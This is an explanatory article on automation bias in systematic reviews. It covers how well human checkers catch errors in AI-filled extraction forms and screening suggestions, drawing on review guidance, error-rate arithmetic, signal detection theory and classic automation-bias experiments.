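# Automation bias when people check machine-filled extraction forms and screening decisions

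## How machine suggestions enter a systematic review, and what the human check is for

A systematic review is a study of other studies. Reviewers fix a question in advance, search for every study that bears on it, decide by stated criteria which ones to include, and copy the relevant facts and figures from each into a common form. They then combine the results, often by meta-analysis, which is a weighted average of the studies' effects. Doctors, guideline committees and governments rely on these reviews because a single trial rarely settles a question. The work is slow, and software makers now sell tools that sort the search results, propose which studies to keep, and fill in the form. A person then checks the machine's work. The known danger at this step is automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. A checker with this bias leaves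 wrong values in the form, and the machine's mistakes are published under the human authors' names.

### One study's route through a review

Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, reviewed how well tools such as ChatGPT do review work, but they used people for their own screening and extraction, as is usual. Screening means deciding which studies to include, first from titles and abstracts and then from full texts. Their searches found 3,071 distinct records, each consisting of a title and usually an abstract. Two team members independently read each record, and the team selected 131 to read in full, again in pairs. They kept 19, including a Danish study by Jensen and colleagues that tried ChatGPT-4o on data extraction.

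The next step was data extraction, which means copying set items from the study into a form or calculating them. For the Danish study, the items included the country, the setting (health), the model, the task, the results, and the human standard that the investigators compared the machine with, which was a consensus of three reviewers. Clinical reviews tend to require more items. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), the plan for an experiment on 100 paediatric trials, lists 70 items per trial, 26 of which depend on other items. For example, anyone who picks the wrong primary outcome will also record the wrong time point and the wrong estimate.

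Wrong numbers are easy to miss when reading. Clark and colleagues' text says 2,971 records were excluded on title and abstract, but 3,071 less the 131 they kept is 2,940. The difference of 31 equals the number of duplicates they had removed from one of their searches, so whoever calculated the 2,971 probably forgot to subtract these. That error is inconsequential, but a wrong treatment effect might matter a good deal, and if the review team misses it, others are unlikely to catch it. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) warn in *Collecting data*, a chapter of the handbook that most reviewers in medicine use, that peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely detect errors made at extraction.

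### Where the machine comes in

Ranking is the lightest form of help. Software sorts the records by likely relevance, and the reviewer reads from the top. She judges each title and abstract without seeing a suggested decision, but the position is a hint, since she knows that record 12 scored well and record 2,900 badly. If the team stops before the end of the list, nobody reads the remaining records.

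Other tools show an include or exclude suggestion beside each record, sometimes with a reason. The reviewer sees the suggestion before forming her own judgment, and she can agree with it faster than she can read the abstract.

In data extraction, the machine's suggestions appear as values in a pre-filled form. The person checking the form sees each value, perhaps with the passage it came from, and compares it with the article. The number of wrong values depends on the model. In the studies that Clark and colleagues reviewed, which all tested models from 2024 or earlier, the models got between 4% and 31% of extracted items wrong. The median was 14%, or about ten errors per article on a 70-item form. With a newer model that makes one error per article, the checker has to find one wrong value among 69 right ones.

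A machine can also work as a second extractor. The person fills in an empty form from the article without seeing the machine's answers, and someone compares the two sets of answers only afterwards.

More than 450 universities, societies and hospitals use review software from Covidence, and the company describes several of these forms in an account of its own product. The software reorders records for screening and suggests values for extraction, while "final verification and acceptance always remain with the reviewer." However, a classifier that recognises randomised controlled trials (experiments that assign patients to treatments by chance) can exclude all other records automatically, without a person seeing them. The company gives the classifier's recall, the share of true trials that it keeps, as above 99%, so it could still miss up to one trial in a hundred.

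Covidence also says that it tunes its extraction suggestions for precision, withholding low-confidence guesses so that the values it does offer should be right. That seems sensible, but a tool tuned this way will presumably leave more fields empty, so some of what the checker has to find will be missing from the form.

### A second reader, or a checker

Verification means checking an existing value or decision against its source, so the checker sees the answer first. In independent dual extraction, two people extract the same data without seeing each other's work, and then compare their results. Both methods cover every field twice, though in verification the first pass may be done by a machine. They are different safeguards because only dual extraction produces two independent answers.

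Suppose the first extractor, human or machine, gets a share *e*₁ of the fields wrong, and a second person working from the article alone would get a share *e*₂ wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on *e*₁ × *e*₂ of the fields. With an invented error rate of one in ten for each, that is one field in a hundred. Even fewer errors would go unnoticed, because only identical mistakes produce matching answers. When the two make different mistakes on the same field, their answers disagree, and the disagreement sends them back to the article.

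Under verification, a wrong value survives whenever the checker fails to notice it. If the checker detects a share *c* of the machine's errors, the error rate after checking is *e*₁ × (1 − *c*). To match the one in a hundred above, she must catch nine errors in ten. If she catches half, five fields in a hundred stay wrong. The two methods have the same final error rate only when 1 − *c* equals *e*₂, meaning that a person shown a wrong answer misses the truth as often as she would with an empty box.

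A checker who sees the first answer before reading the article is no longer independent of it. If two people read the article without seeing each other's answers and both write 142, their agreement is evidence that the article reports 142. If one person writes 142 and the other ticks it, the tick may mean that she found the number in the results table, that 142 looked plausible, or that she was tired. Her answer depends partly on the article and partly on the first answer, and nobody knows how much it depends on each without measuring it.

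The arithmetic somewhat overstates the benefit of dual extraction. Real readers are not fully independent, since a badly labelled table will mislead both of them, and it may well mislead a machine too. The readers also have to settle their disagreements correctly. Li and colleagues regard this as mostly easy, because usually one of the two has made a mistake and a short discussion finds it. Besides its lower cost, verification lets a checker with a value and a page reference go straight to the right place. Still, Li and colleagues cite a comparison, with no machine involved, in which two independent extractors made fewer errors than one extractor followed by a verifier.

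Dual extraction keeps most of its benefit when a machine is the second extractor, as long as the reviewer records her answers before seeing the machine's. If their answers differ, she sees the machine's and may abandon a correct answer of her own, but this can happen only on the disputed fields, and her first answer stays on record.

The paediatric experiment uses the other arrangement. In one team, a person extracts the data and a second person verifies it. In the other, a person prompts the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to extract the data and a second person verifies its output. An adjudicator who does not know which team produced which answers then rules on the items where the teams differ. No one rechecks the items where they agree, so if both teams make the same mistake, it will count as correct.

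### Names for what goes wrong

Five terms recur in research on checking, and writers do not always distinguish between them. Suppose a review team is collecting trials of a blood-pressure drug.

Automation bias can occur during screening. For example, a reviewer reads an abstract and finds that it meets every criterion, but the software has marked it "exclude". She excludes it because she assumes the software must have detected a problem, though nothing in the abstract supports that assumption.

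Automation complacency is checking a machine less often or less closely because it is usually right. For example, a reviewer might find the pre-filled sample sizes correct in forty articles in a row and, from the forty-first on, stop opening the articles to check. She may have no view about the value in the forty-first form.

Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen value on a judgement, whether or not the value came from a machine. One trial reports its result only as a graph. With a blank form, the reviewer would have read the bar as 146, but because the field already contains 142, she reads it as 143.

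A commission error is accepting a wrong value or decision that the machine supplied. For example, suppose a trial with 100 patients in each group reports a mean blood pressure with a standard error of 1.2, and the machine enters 1.2 in the form's field for the standard deviation. The standard deviation describes the spread among patients and equals the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of patients, so the correct value is 12. The checker takes the trouble to find 1.2 in the article, but approves it without checking which statistic it is. If this happens for both groups, the trial's variance comes out 100 times too small, and a meta-analysis that weights each trial by the inverse of its variance gives this one 100 times the weight it should have.

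An omission error occurs when a checker leaves a mistake in place because the machine gave no prompt. The same trial reports, in a supplementary table, how many patients withdrew because of side effects, but the machine has left that field blank, and the checker, moving from value to value, passes over it. Li and colleagues advise designing forms so that no field can stay empty, with options such as "not reported" and "cannot tell". Their advice was meant for human extractors, but it is useful here too, because a checker can test "not reported" against the article.

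Anyone with the article and the finished form can count errors of commission and omission, but the form alone will not show whether bias, complacency, anchoring or bad luck caused them.

### What the rules ask for

Cochrane, the international organisation behind the handbook, sets the best-known standards for reviews in health care. It requires at least two people to extract outcome data independently, and the team to define in advance how it will resolve disagreements. For study characteristics, such as the setting or the participants' ages, it rates the same procedure "highly desirable". Li and colleagues explain that duplication lowers the risk of mistakes and keeps one person's biases from influencing which data are recorded. On a plain reading, having one person verify a pre-filled form does not meet the rule for outcome data, because only one person has worked on the form and did not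 work independently of the existing entries.

That chapter is in version 6.5 of the handbook, from 2024, but its text dates from October 2019, before language models could fill in a form. In June 2026, the planners of the paediatric experiment still cited double extraction as Cochrane's rule. On 10 November 2026, Cochrane announced on its page *We change lives* wider updates to the handbook, including a first chapter on living systematic reviews, which authors keep current as new studies appear.

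In November 2025, Cochrane published a joint position on AI with the Campbell Collaboration (which covers social policy), JBI (an Australian health-evidence organisation) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) permits AI where review authors can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. Review authors remain accountable for everything, and people must oversee the AI. They must report any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", including eligibility decisions and extracted data, and describe any steps they took to verify its output. The statement also sees a use for AI as a second "reviewer" where only one person screens abstracts, a practice that misses an estimated 13% of relevant studies. It does not specify whether that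 person should decide before or after seeing the AI's suggestion, although by the arithmetic above a good part of the benefit depends on the order.

Cochrane's group for rapid reviews, which shorten the usual methods to meet a deadline, is stricter. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2025) tell review authors not to automate any step fully and to have a human reviewer verify all AI outputs. They call for "sustained human oversight, despite its own fallibility", a rare acknowledgement in this literature that the human checker may also fail, but they do not examine how often this happens.

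Both positions rest on RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations that more than 30 authors from evidence organisations around the world have developed since 2024. It now consists of three papers, which cover practice, building and evaluating tools, and choosing and using them. Thomas and Hair presented the current guidance to a committee of the US National Academies in April 2026, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. In October, Cochrane was still teaching its framework for handing a task to a tool, in the webinar *A framework for selecting and using AI tools*.

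Thomas and Hair distinguish validation, in which a team tests within its own review whether a tool performs well enough on the task, from verification, in which people check that particular outputs are correct. They put screening and data extraction under validation, and text drafting and the translation of search queries under verification. The software vendor Nested Knowledge, in *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, reads the April 2026 text as allowing a team to use some outputs without full verification, provided that validation within the review finds them adequate. Flemyng and Lenkewitz describe a similar case in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*. If a screening tool performs acceptably, it could make the decisions itself, with disagreements flagged and every decision open to audit. Otherwise, it could make suggestions and leave the decisions to the review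 authors. This is hard to reconcile with the rapid-review group's insistence that a person verify everything.

Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the field has no consensus on how well a tool must perform. Knowledgespeak reported that Cochrane has set up a study to test AI tools against a dual-human standard in about 15 review updates, with measures and thresholds fixed in advance. Meanwhile, Thomas and Hair advise teams to decide what performance is acceptable based on how much harm a tool's errors could do and how much human oversight there will be. A team may therefore accept a weaker tool because a person will be checking it.

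That makes the catch rate matter, but measuring it is not part of Cochrane's extraction rules, the two position statements, or Thomas and Hair's account of RAISE. The validation they call for tests the tool. For the human check, Thomas and Hair's reporting template has a space for the degree of oversight, "such as any steps taken to review, verify, or override" the machine's outputs. A team can fill that space by writing that a second author checked every field, whether that author found all of the machine's errors or none.

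## Why final accuracy does not show whether anyone checked

A review team might also report that 96% of the fields in its checked forms are correct. That could mean the checker caught most of a poor machine's mistakes, or that the machine got 96% right and the checker accepted every value. Telling these apart requires the machine's error rate, *e*, and the checker's catch rate, *c*, both as before, plus the false correction rate, *f*, which is the share of the machine's correct values that the checker rejects or changes.

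### What a check removes and what it adds

The earlier formula for verification, *e*₁ × (1 − *c*), leaves out the right values that a checker spoils. With these included, the share of fields still wrong after the check is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This assumes that she corrects every error she detects, and that every right value she rejects ends up wrong. Neither is always true. Someone who notices that 1.2 is not a standard deviation may still miscalculate the standard deviation, and someone who doubts a correct 142 may go back to the article, find 142 and enter it again.

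In 1,000 fields with *e* = 5% and *f* = 1%, the machine gets 50 wrong and 950 right. On average, a checker with a catch rate of 40% fixes 20 errors, misses 30 and makes 9.5 right values wrong, leaving 39.5 errors. A checker with a catch rate of 80% leaves 19.5. Final accuracy is 96.05% with the first checker and 98.05% with the second, although the second finds twice as many errors. With no check it is 95%, only about one point lower than with the weaker checker.

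With a better machine, the same two people do harm:

| Checker (*f* = 1%) | Errors left if the machine got 50 of 1,000 wrong | Errors left if it got 10 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 |
| *c* = 40% | 39.5 | 15.9 |
| *c* = 80% | 19.5 | 11.9 |

A check lowers the error rate by *e* × *c* and raises it by (1 − *e*) × *f*, so it lowers the overall error rate only if *c* / *f* is greater than (1 − *e*) / *e*. If the machine gets 5% of values wrong, the checker must catch errors at more than 19 times the rate of spoiling right values. If the machine gets 1% wrong, the checker must catch them at more than 99 times that rate. This calculation treats all fields alike, but a team might reasonably accept a few spoiled country names in exchange for one corrected treatment effect.

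*e* also differs between fields. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) scored models on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when entries are wrong or missing. GPT-5.2, since superseded, scored 0.84 on details of disease outbreaks but 0.59 on quantities such as the reproduction number. The same checker could easily make the low-scoring fields more accurate and the high-scoring ones less accurate.

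Some published figures for accuracy "after human review" assume a very good reviewer. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) used software to extract 804 results from 30 cancer trials. The software got 690 right, so *e* was about 14%, and they put accuracy after review at 97%. A reviewer would reach that accuracy by correcting all 93 errors among the entries marked for review and introducing no new ones. If the reviewer caught 40% of those errors, accuracy would be about 90%.

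### Recovering the catch rate from published figures

The acceptance rate, the share of all machine outputs that the checker leaves unchanged, also doesn't show how well someone checked, though it looks like a more direct measure. A rate of 97% could come from a perfect checker and a machine with 3% errors, or from the 40% checker above and a machine with 5% errors. Even a rate that matches the machine's accuracy is weak evidence of checking. A person who rejects one value in twenty at random accepts 95% of them, the ideal rate for a machine with 5% errors, but catches only 5% of its mistakes.

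Some evaluations use acceptance as a measure of quality. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two staff members separately reviewed 507 findings that an agent had drafted about ten scholars. The main measure was the "usable rate", the share of findings that both accepted or edited. The paper calls this a conservative floor because either reviewer could veto a finding. That is reasonable if both read the evidence, but two reviewers who accepted everything unread would have produced a usable rate of 100%.

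If people can only accept or reject, however, acceptance and accuracy together give the catch rate. Accuracy here means the share of judgements that are right:

accuracy = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *ec*

acceptance rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *c*)

Correct values that the person accepts count towards both, so they cancel when one line is subtracted from the other. What remains is *e*(2*c* − 1), which gives

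*c* = 1/2 + (accuracy − acceptance rate)/(2*e*)

Adding the two lines instead gives *f* = 1 − (accuracy + acceptance rate − *e*)/(2(1 − *e*)). Both results hold only if the two published figures cover the same items, nobody could skip an item, and *e* is the true error rate among the items people saw.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) published the necessary figures. They asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 answers each, supposedly extracted by an AI from three popular-science articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and another read an explanation by a language model that the researchers had told to justify the answer. The last two columns are calculated from their results using the formulas above.

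| What participants saw | Accuracy | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | False correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

The groups' accuracy figures were within five points of each other, and the differences were not statistically significant. But when Irons and colleagues compared the groups on the wrong answers alone, the explanation group did significantly worse, with a catch rate about half that of the other two. The researchers had dropped articles on which a participant opened little or none of the supporting material, so these catch rates are for people who at least looked.

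The method works less well on ordinary forms, where errors are rarer. Because the formula divides by 2*e*, a discrepancy of one percentage point in the published figures shifts the estimated catch rate by less than two points when *e* is 30%, but by ten points when *e* is 5%. A team with an accurate machine will get a more reliable estimate by planting known mistakes.

### Ability to tell, and willingness to accept

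The people who read explanations may have become worse at recognising a wrong answer, or only more willing to accept one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by modelling how much doubt each value raises in the checker's mind. Wrong values raise more doubt on average, but some right values look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The checker rejects a value when her doubt passes a threshold.

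Her sensitivity, or ability to tell right values from wrong ones, is the distance between the average doubt each kind raises. It is written *d*′ and measured in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that at *d*′ = 0, a person cannot tell right values from wrong ones and rejects both equally often. Her response bias is where she sets the threshold of doubt for rejecting a value. If she lowers it, she catches more errors but also rejects more right values. In the simplest version, which assumes two bell curves of equal width, *d*′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve.

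For the three groups in the experiment, this gives a *d*′ of about 2.0 with the full article, 1.9 with the paragraphs and 1.8 with the explanation. These values are rough because they come from group averages, but they are close together, so the explanation seems mainly to have moved the threshold. By contrast, the two checkers in the worked example have the same false correction rate but differ in ability, with a *d*′ of about 2.1 and 3.2.

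*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes signal detection theory as a general framework for studying how people detect an AI's errors, and *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) applies it to people validating extracted information. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates how often people follow a machine from how well they tell cases apart. The distinction matters in practice because telling people to be more suspicious only makes them readier to call a value wrong, not better at telling wrong values from right ones. If they are poor at this, they will miss fewer errors but change more correct values to wrong ones.

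The best threshold also depends on the machine's error rate, *e*. If all mistakes are equally bad, a checker should reject a value only when the evidence she sees is more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely if the value is wrong as if it is right. That ratio is 2.3 when *e* is 30%, and 19 when *e* is 5%. The group with the full article caught errors at about 8 times the rate at which it rejected right answers. This was good enough for a machine with 30% errors, but with 5% errors the same rates would leave about 10% of fields wrong, twice as many as with no check. The explanation group, which looked careless, would leave 4.8% wrong. A high acceptance rate can therefore be the right response to a good machine, although people might adjust their threshold if errors were rarer, and in a real review they would probably restore some of the values they had wrongly doubted.

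People can also be too reluctant to accept an AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which 1,229 people made judgements such as diagnosing skin lesions or spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. They distinguished only weakly between right and wrong answers (*d*′ of about 0.4), and they leaned strongly towards rejection even though the AI was right in most of these disputes. However, they had their own view to defend, whereas someone opening a pre-filled form usually doesn't.

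People's threshold for rejecting a value can shift while their accuracy barely changes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures against tables from company reports. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Some workers had to supply the right value whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors than the other workers but also rejected fewer correct values, and accuracy was 68% in one group and 66% in the other.

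### When two checkers see the same suggestion

Teams often report how well two reviewers agreed. This agreement is informative when the reviewers extract data independently, but some tools now measure it between reviewers who started with the same machine answers. In *EviStreams* (2026), a tool for medical reviews, two reviewers who cannot see each other's work each accept or correct the answers in the same pre-filled form. An adjudicator settles their disagreements, and the software reports their agreement.

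Suppose each of two reviewers has a catch rate of 40% and a false correction rate of 1%, and the machine gets 50 of 1,000 fields wrong. If they miss errors independently, at least one of them will catch 32 of the 50, so the second reviewer is worth having. They will agree on about 96% of fields, including 18 where both have accepted a wrong value, which the adjudicator never sees. In this example, higher agreement goes with worse data. Two reviewers who opened no articles would agree on 100% of fields and leave all 50 errors. Two people who filled in blank forms, each making errors in 5% of fields, would agree on only about 90%, and both would be wrong on two or three fields.

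Anchoring makes this more likely, as *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) showed with five trained students who labelled the grammar of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student worked from scratch and another reviewed the result, while two more each corrected the output of a different program. The programs tagged parts of speech with 95.3% and 95.6% accuracy when scored against the labels made from scratch. Each scored about 97.7% against the labels students had made by correcting its output, so roughly half of its errors disappeared. This improvement was not real, because a student who did not know the labels' origin tended to prefer the one made from scratch where the two versions differed, in 64% of cases for one of the programs.

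A review team can make the same mistake when it measures *e*. If its reference standard, the set of answers it treats as correct, consists of forms that people produced by checking the same machine's output, every error they missed counts as a correct answer. The team then overestimates how accurate both the machine and its checkers are.

Machine suggestions can sway people more when the right answer is a matter of interpretation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara asked online workers to assign themes to quotes from community conversations, with five workers per quote. Of the labels GPT-4 suggested, only 8% were chosen by all five workers when they had no help, compared with 38% when the form highlighted those labels in advance. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model also rose, from 43.9% to 71.5%, once they could see its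 suggestions.

Higher agreement does not always mean that the suggestions have distorted people's answers. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), annotators who saw suggestions agreed with each other slightly more, by about 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But annotators who saw suggestions agreed with those who didn't as well as annotators without suggestions agreed with each other. A review team can run the same comparison by having someone extract a sample of articles into blank forms. If the reviewers with pre-filled forms agree with each other much more than they agree with that person, the shared suggestions probably explain much of the difference.

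## Why people accept an answer that is already there

Two reviewers who share a machine's suggestions can agree on its mistakes only if each accepts values she would not have written herself. Psychologists have studied such acceptance since the early 1990s, mostly with pilots, students at flight simulators, and people searching pictures for hidden objects. Their main explanations are that accepting saves effort, that people shift their judgements towards a number they are shown, that they turn their attention elsewhere once a machine has been right for a while, and that rare things are easy to miss. Several of these can operate at once, but they lead to different predictions about what happens as the software improves. None of the experiments involved extracting data for a systematic review, so they show that the effects exist but not how large they are in a review team.

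### The simulated-flight experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest figures. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, and had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always right. The aid prompted correctly on 88 events, gave no prompt on six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

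Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six silent events, or 3%. Students with it missed 2.44, or 41%. These are omission errors. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 3.92 times out of six, or 65%, although the correct reading was on the same screen. These are commission errors, and only one student made none. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students 65% accuracy on the silent events, but 2.44 misses in six makes it 59%. The 41% error rate in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) fits the averages.)

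According to the abstract of the 1999 article, people without the aid outperformed those with it. They did so on the twelve events where the aid failed, but not over the whole session. The table shows average numbers of correct responses. Skitka reports the first and last rows, and the other two are derived from the error counts and by subtraction.

| What the aid did | Students with the aid | Students without it |
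|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt (88 events) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| No prompt (6 events) | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Wrong instruction (6 events) | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved its users' results on about eleven events and worsened them on about six. The scoring overstates how well both groups did on events the aid did not flag, because any button press counted as noticing, while on ordinary events the response had to be correct.

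Professional pilots did no better in a related test. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

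### Saving effort, and the pull of a number

Skitka and colleagues argue that people avoid mental work when they can. A prompt spares students from scanning the map and gauges, so they use it instead of looking. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) contrast this with the view that people trust the machine more than its record deserves. The students' questionnaire answers favour the effort account on one point, because they underestimated the aid's accuracy. They thought its instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of the wrong instructions, even though they could check them by glancing at another part of the screen.

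The students' other answers fit less well with the idea that they used the aid to save effort. Students with the aid reported as much effort as the others and tracked the target no better, so it isn't clear where any saved effort went. Those who thought that the aid made them more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges, made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (about 0.6 to 0.7). That looks more like trust, or like leaving a job to a colleague, than like saving effort. However, the students answered after the flights, and those who had relied on the aid may have explained their reliance to themselves in this way.

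The evidence on responsibility is mixed. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes as people working alone. But Macnamara's commentary on AI data extraction, *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, cites research in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied more on an algorithm. So reminding review authors that they remain accountable for everything, as the position statements do, may not make them check more carefully.

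Telling people to check does not seem to be enough either. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly alone or in pairs. Telling them during training that they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or giving the pilot a partner. Explaining the two kinds of error helped somewhat. These students followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they made just as many omission errors.

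There is better evidence for the effort account when the work needed to make a correction is varied. The online workers who checked emissions figures missed more errors when they had to supply the right value for each figure they rejected. The difficulty of checking seems to matter too. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite an earlier review which concluded that people are more likely to trust a machine too much when its output is harder to verify. By that reasoning, a reviewer would check a sample size that appears in the abstract but accept an adjusted effect from page 9 of a supplement, even though the adjusted effect is more likely to be wrong.

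People can anchor on a number even when they are making an effort and don't trust it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 after a 10 and 45 after a 65, even though the number plainly had nothing to do with the United Nations.

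Most extraction is copying, and a reviewer who finds "142 patients" in the article has little reason to adjust that number towards the 124 in the form. Anchoring should matter more when she has to read a value off a bar graph, estimate a missing standard deviation, or decide how long follow-up lasted. It can be distinguished from simple neglect because even the values she corrects will tend to be too close to the machine's. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people deciding with an AI anchored more strongly when they had little time.

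### Attention elsewhere, and errors that seldom come

Complacency may simply mean that a reviewer is attending to other work, such as judging how well the trial was run. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993 with people who flew a simulator by hand while an automatic system monitored for faults. Participants caught only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, but about four in five when its reliability rose and fell every ten minutes. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all of the missed faults, whether or not the system's reliability varied.

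Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained complacency and automation bias together. Jovchevski and colleagues summarise their account as saying that, in both, people trust the machine too much and stop attending to the evidence against it. The bias tends to be stronger when a machine recommends a specific action than when it supports the person's own analysis. A value already in a field is close to a specific recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a review that found automation bias even in people with only one task, such as reading heart tracings with a computer's interpretation beside them.

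Even someone who gives the task her full attention may miss an error because errors are rare. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching displays somewhat like baggage X-rays missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with young adults looking for a tool among toys, clothes and other objects. Those who could not change their answers missed 10% of tools when half of the displays contained one, 19% when one in ten did, and 31% when one in fifty did. False alarms fell from 0.7% to 0.06% as tools became rarer.

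These rates give a *d*′, the measure of ability from signal detection theory, of about 3.7 at all three levels. The searchers remained equally able to tell a tool from a toy, but became more reluctant to report a tool. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found the same pattern in 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People needed more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, and this shift grew as targets became rarer. Their ability to detect targets did not reliably change. Small studies reported the largest shifts, a sign of publication bias, so the true average shift is probably smaller than the published one. Professional searchers shifted about as much as novices.

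The effect may be weaker in form checking. Fleck and Mitroff let half of their participants take back the previous answer, and those people missed only 10% of the rarest tools. Without that option, many of the misses were slips by people who saw the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. People clicking quickly through a form presumably make such slips too, but they can usually scroll back and correct them.

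The other reason is feedback. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when participants were told after every display whether they had been right, but a reviewer rarely learns which errors she missed. She does get some feedback, because each time she opens an article and finds that the machine's value was correct, she has more evidence that errors are rare.

Reviewers may also miss a particular kind of mistake because it is rare, even if mistakes overall are more common. Mitroff and Biggs analysed a baggage-screening game in which 30 of the 78 forbidden items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 27% of these items, compared with 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. A machine with a 5% overall error rate may enter a standard error in place of a standard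 deviation only once in a thousand fields, so the reviewer may have stopped looking for that mistake.

### Four principles from survey coding

Survey offices had their own version of the pre-filled form long before language models. A coder turns a written answer, such as a description of someone's job, into a numbered category. A second person then sees the code and approves or changes it. Survey researchers call this dependent verification, because the second judgement depends on the first. Lyberg and colleagues (2012) drew on social psychology to explain why verifiers let wrong codes through, and Beck and colleagues adapted their four principles to machine suggestions:

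- People try to spare their mental capacity. Approving a value takes a click, whereas rejecting it may mean searching a twelve-page article for the right one.
- People decide by rules of thumb. If the first few values were right, a checker may assume that the rest are.
- Liking, familiarity or trust in a source can overrule reasoning. A reviewer who admires the software may read its doubtful values charitably.
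- People expect logic rather than randomness. If the form gives 96 patients and the article mentions 100, a reviewer may suppose that the machine used the number analysed, when in fact it misread a table.

The principles come without catch rates, and Beck and colleagues say that nobody had tested them experimentally on machine suggestions. They derived hypotheses from the first three but not from the expectation of logic, because they could not observe whether a worker assumed that the system had a reason for its suggestion. That expectation seems the most worrying of the four with language models, whose errors often look reasonable. It also differs from saving effort, because the checker works hard to justify the wrong value.

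### When accepting is the better policy

A competing explanation is that people accept a machine's answer because it is usually better than theirs. Macnamara wants people to rely on AI when it is at least as accurate as they are, and not otherwise. In the flight experiment, a student who followed every prompt and did nothing else would have been right on 88 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without the aid, so it is hard to call following the aid irrational.

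But the students could have scored close to 100 by treating the prompt as an alarm and then reading the gauges. Their actual average of 88.67 is almost exactly what they would have scored by always following the prompt. Similarly, if a machine extracts data more accurately than a reviewer working alone, a review team has good reason to use it, but not to accept its values unchecked when the article is available.

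Suppose the machine gets 2% of fields wrong, a reviewer working alone gets 5% wrong, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 fields, only the reviewer will be wrong on 49 and only the machine will be wrong on 19. If she had to settle these disagreements without rechecking the paper, she should side with the machine every time. Usually she can recheck it, and the page will show which number is correct. When the page doesn't settle the question, as with a blurred graph or a vague description of the treatment, deferring to the machine is defensible.

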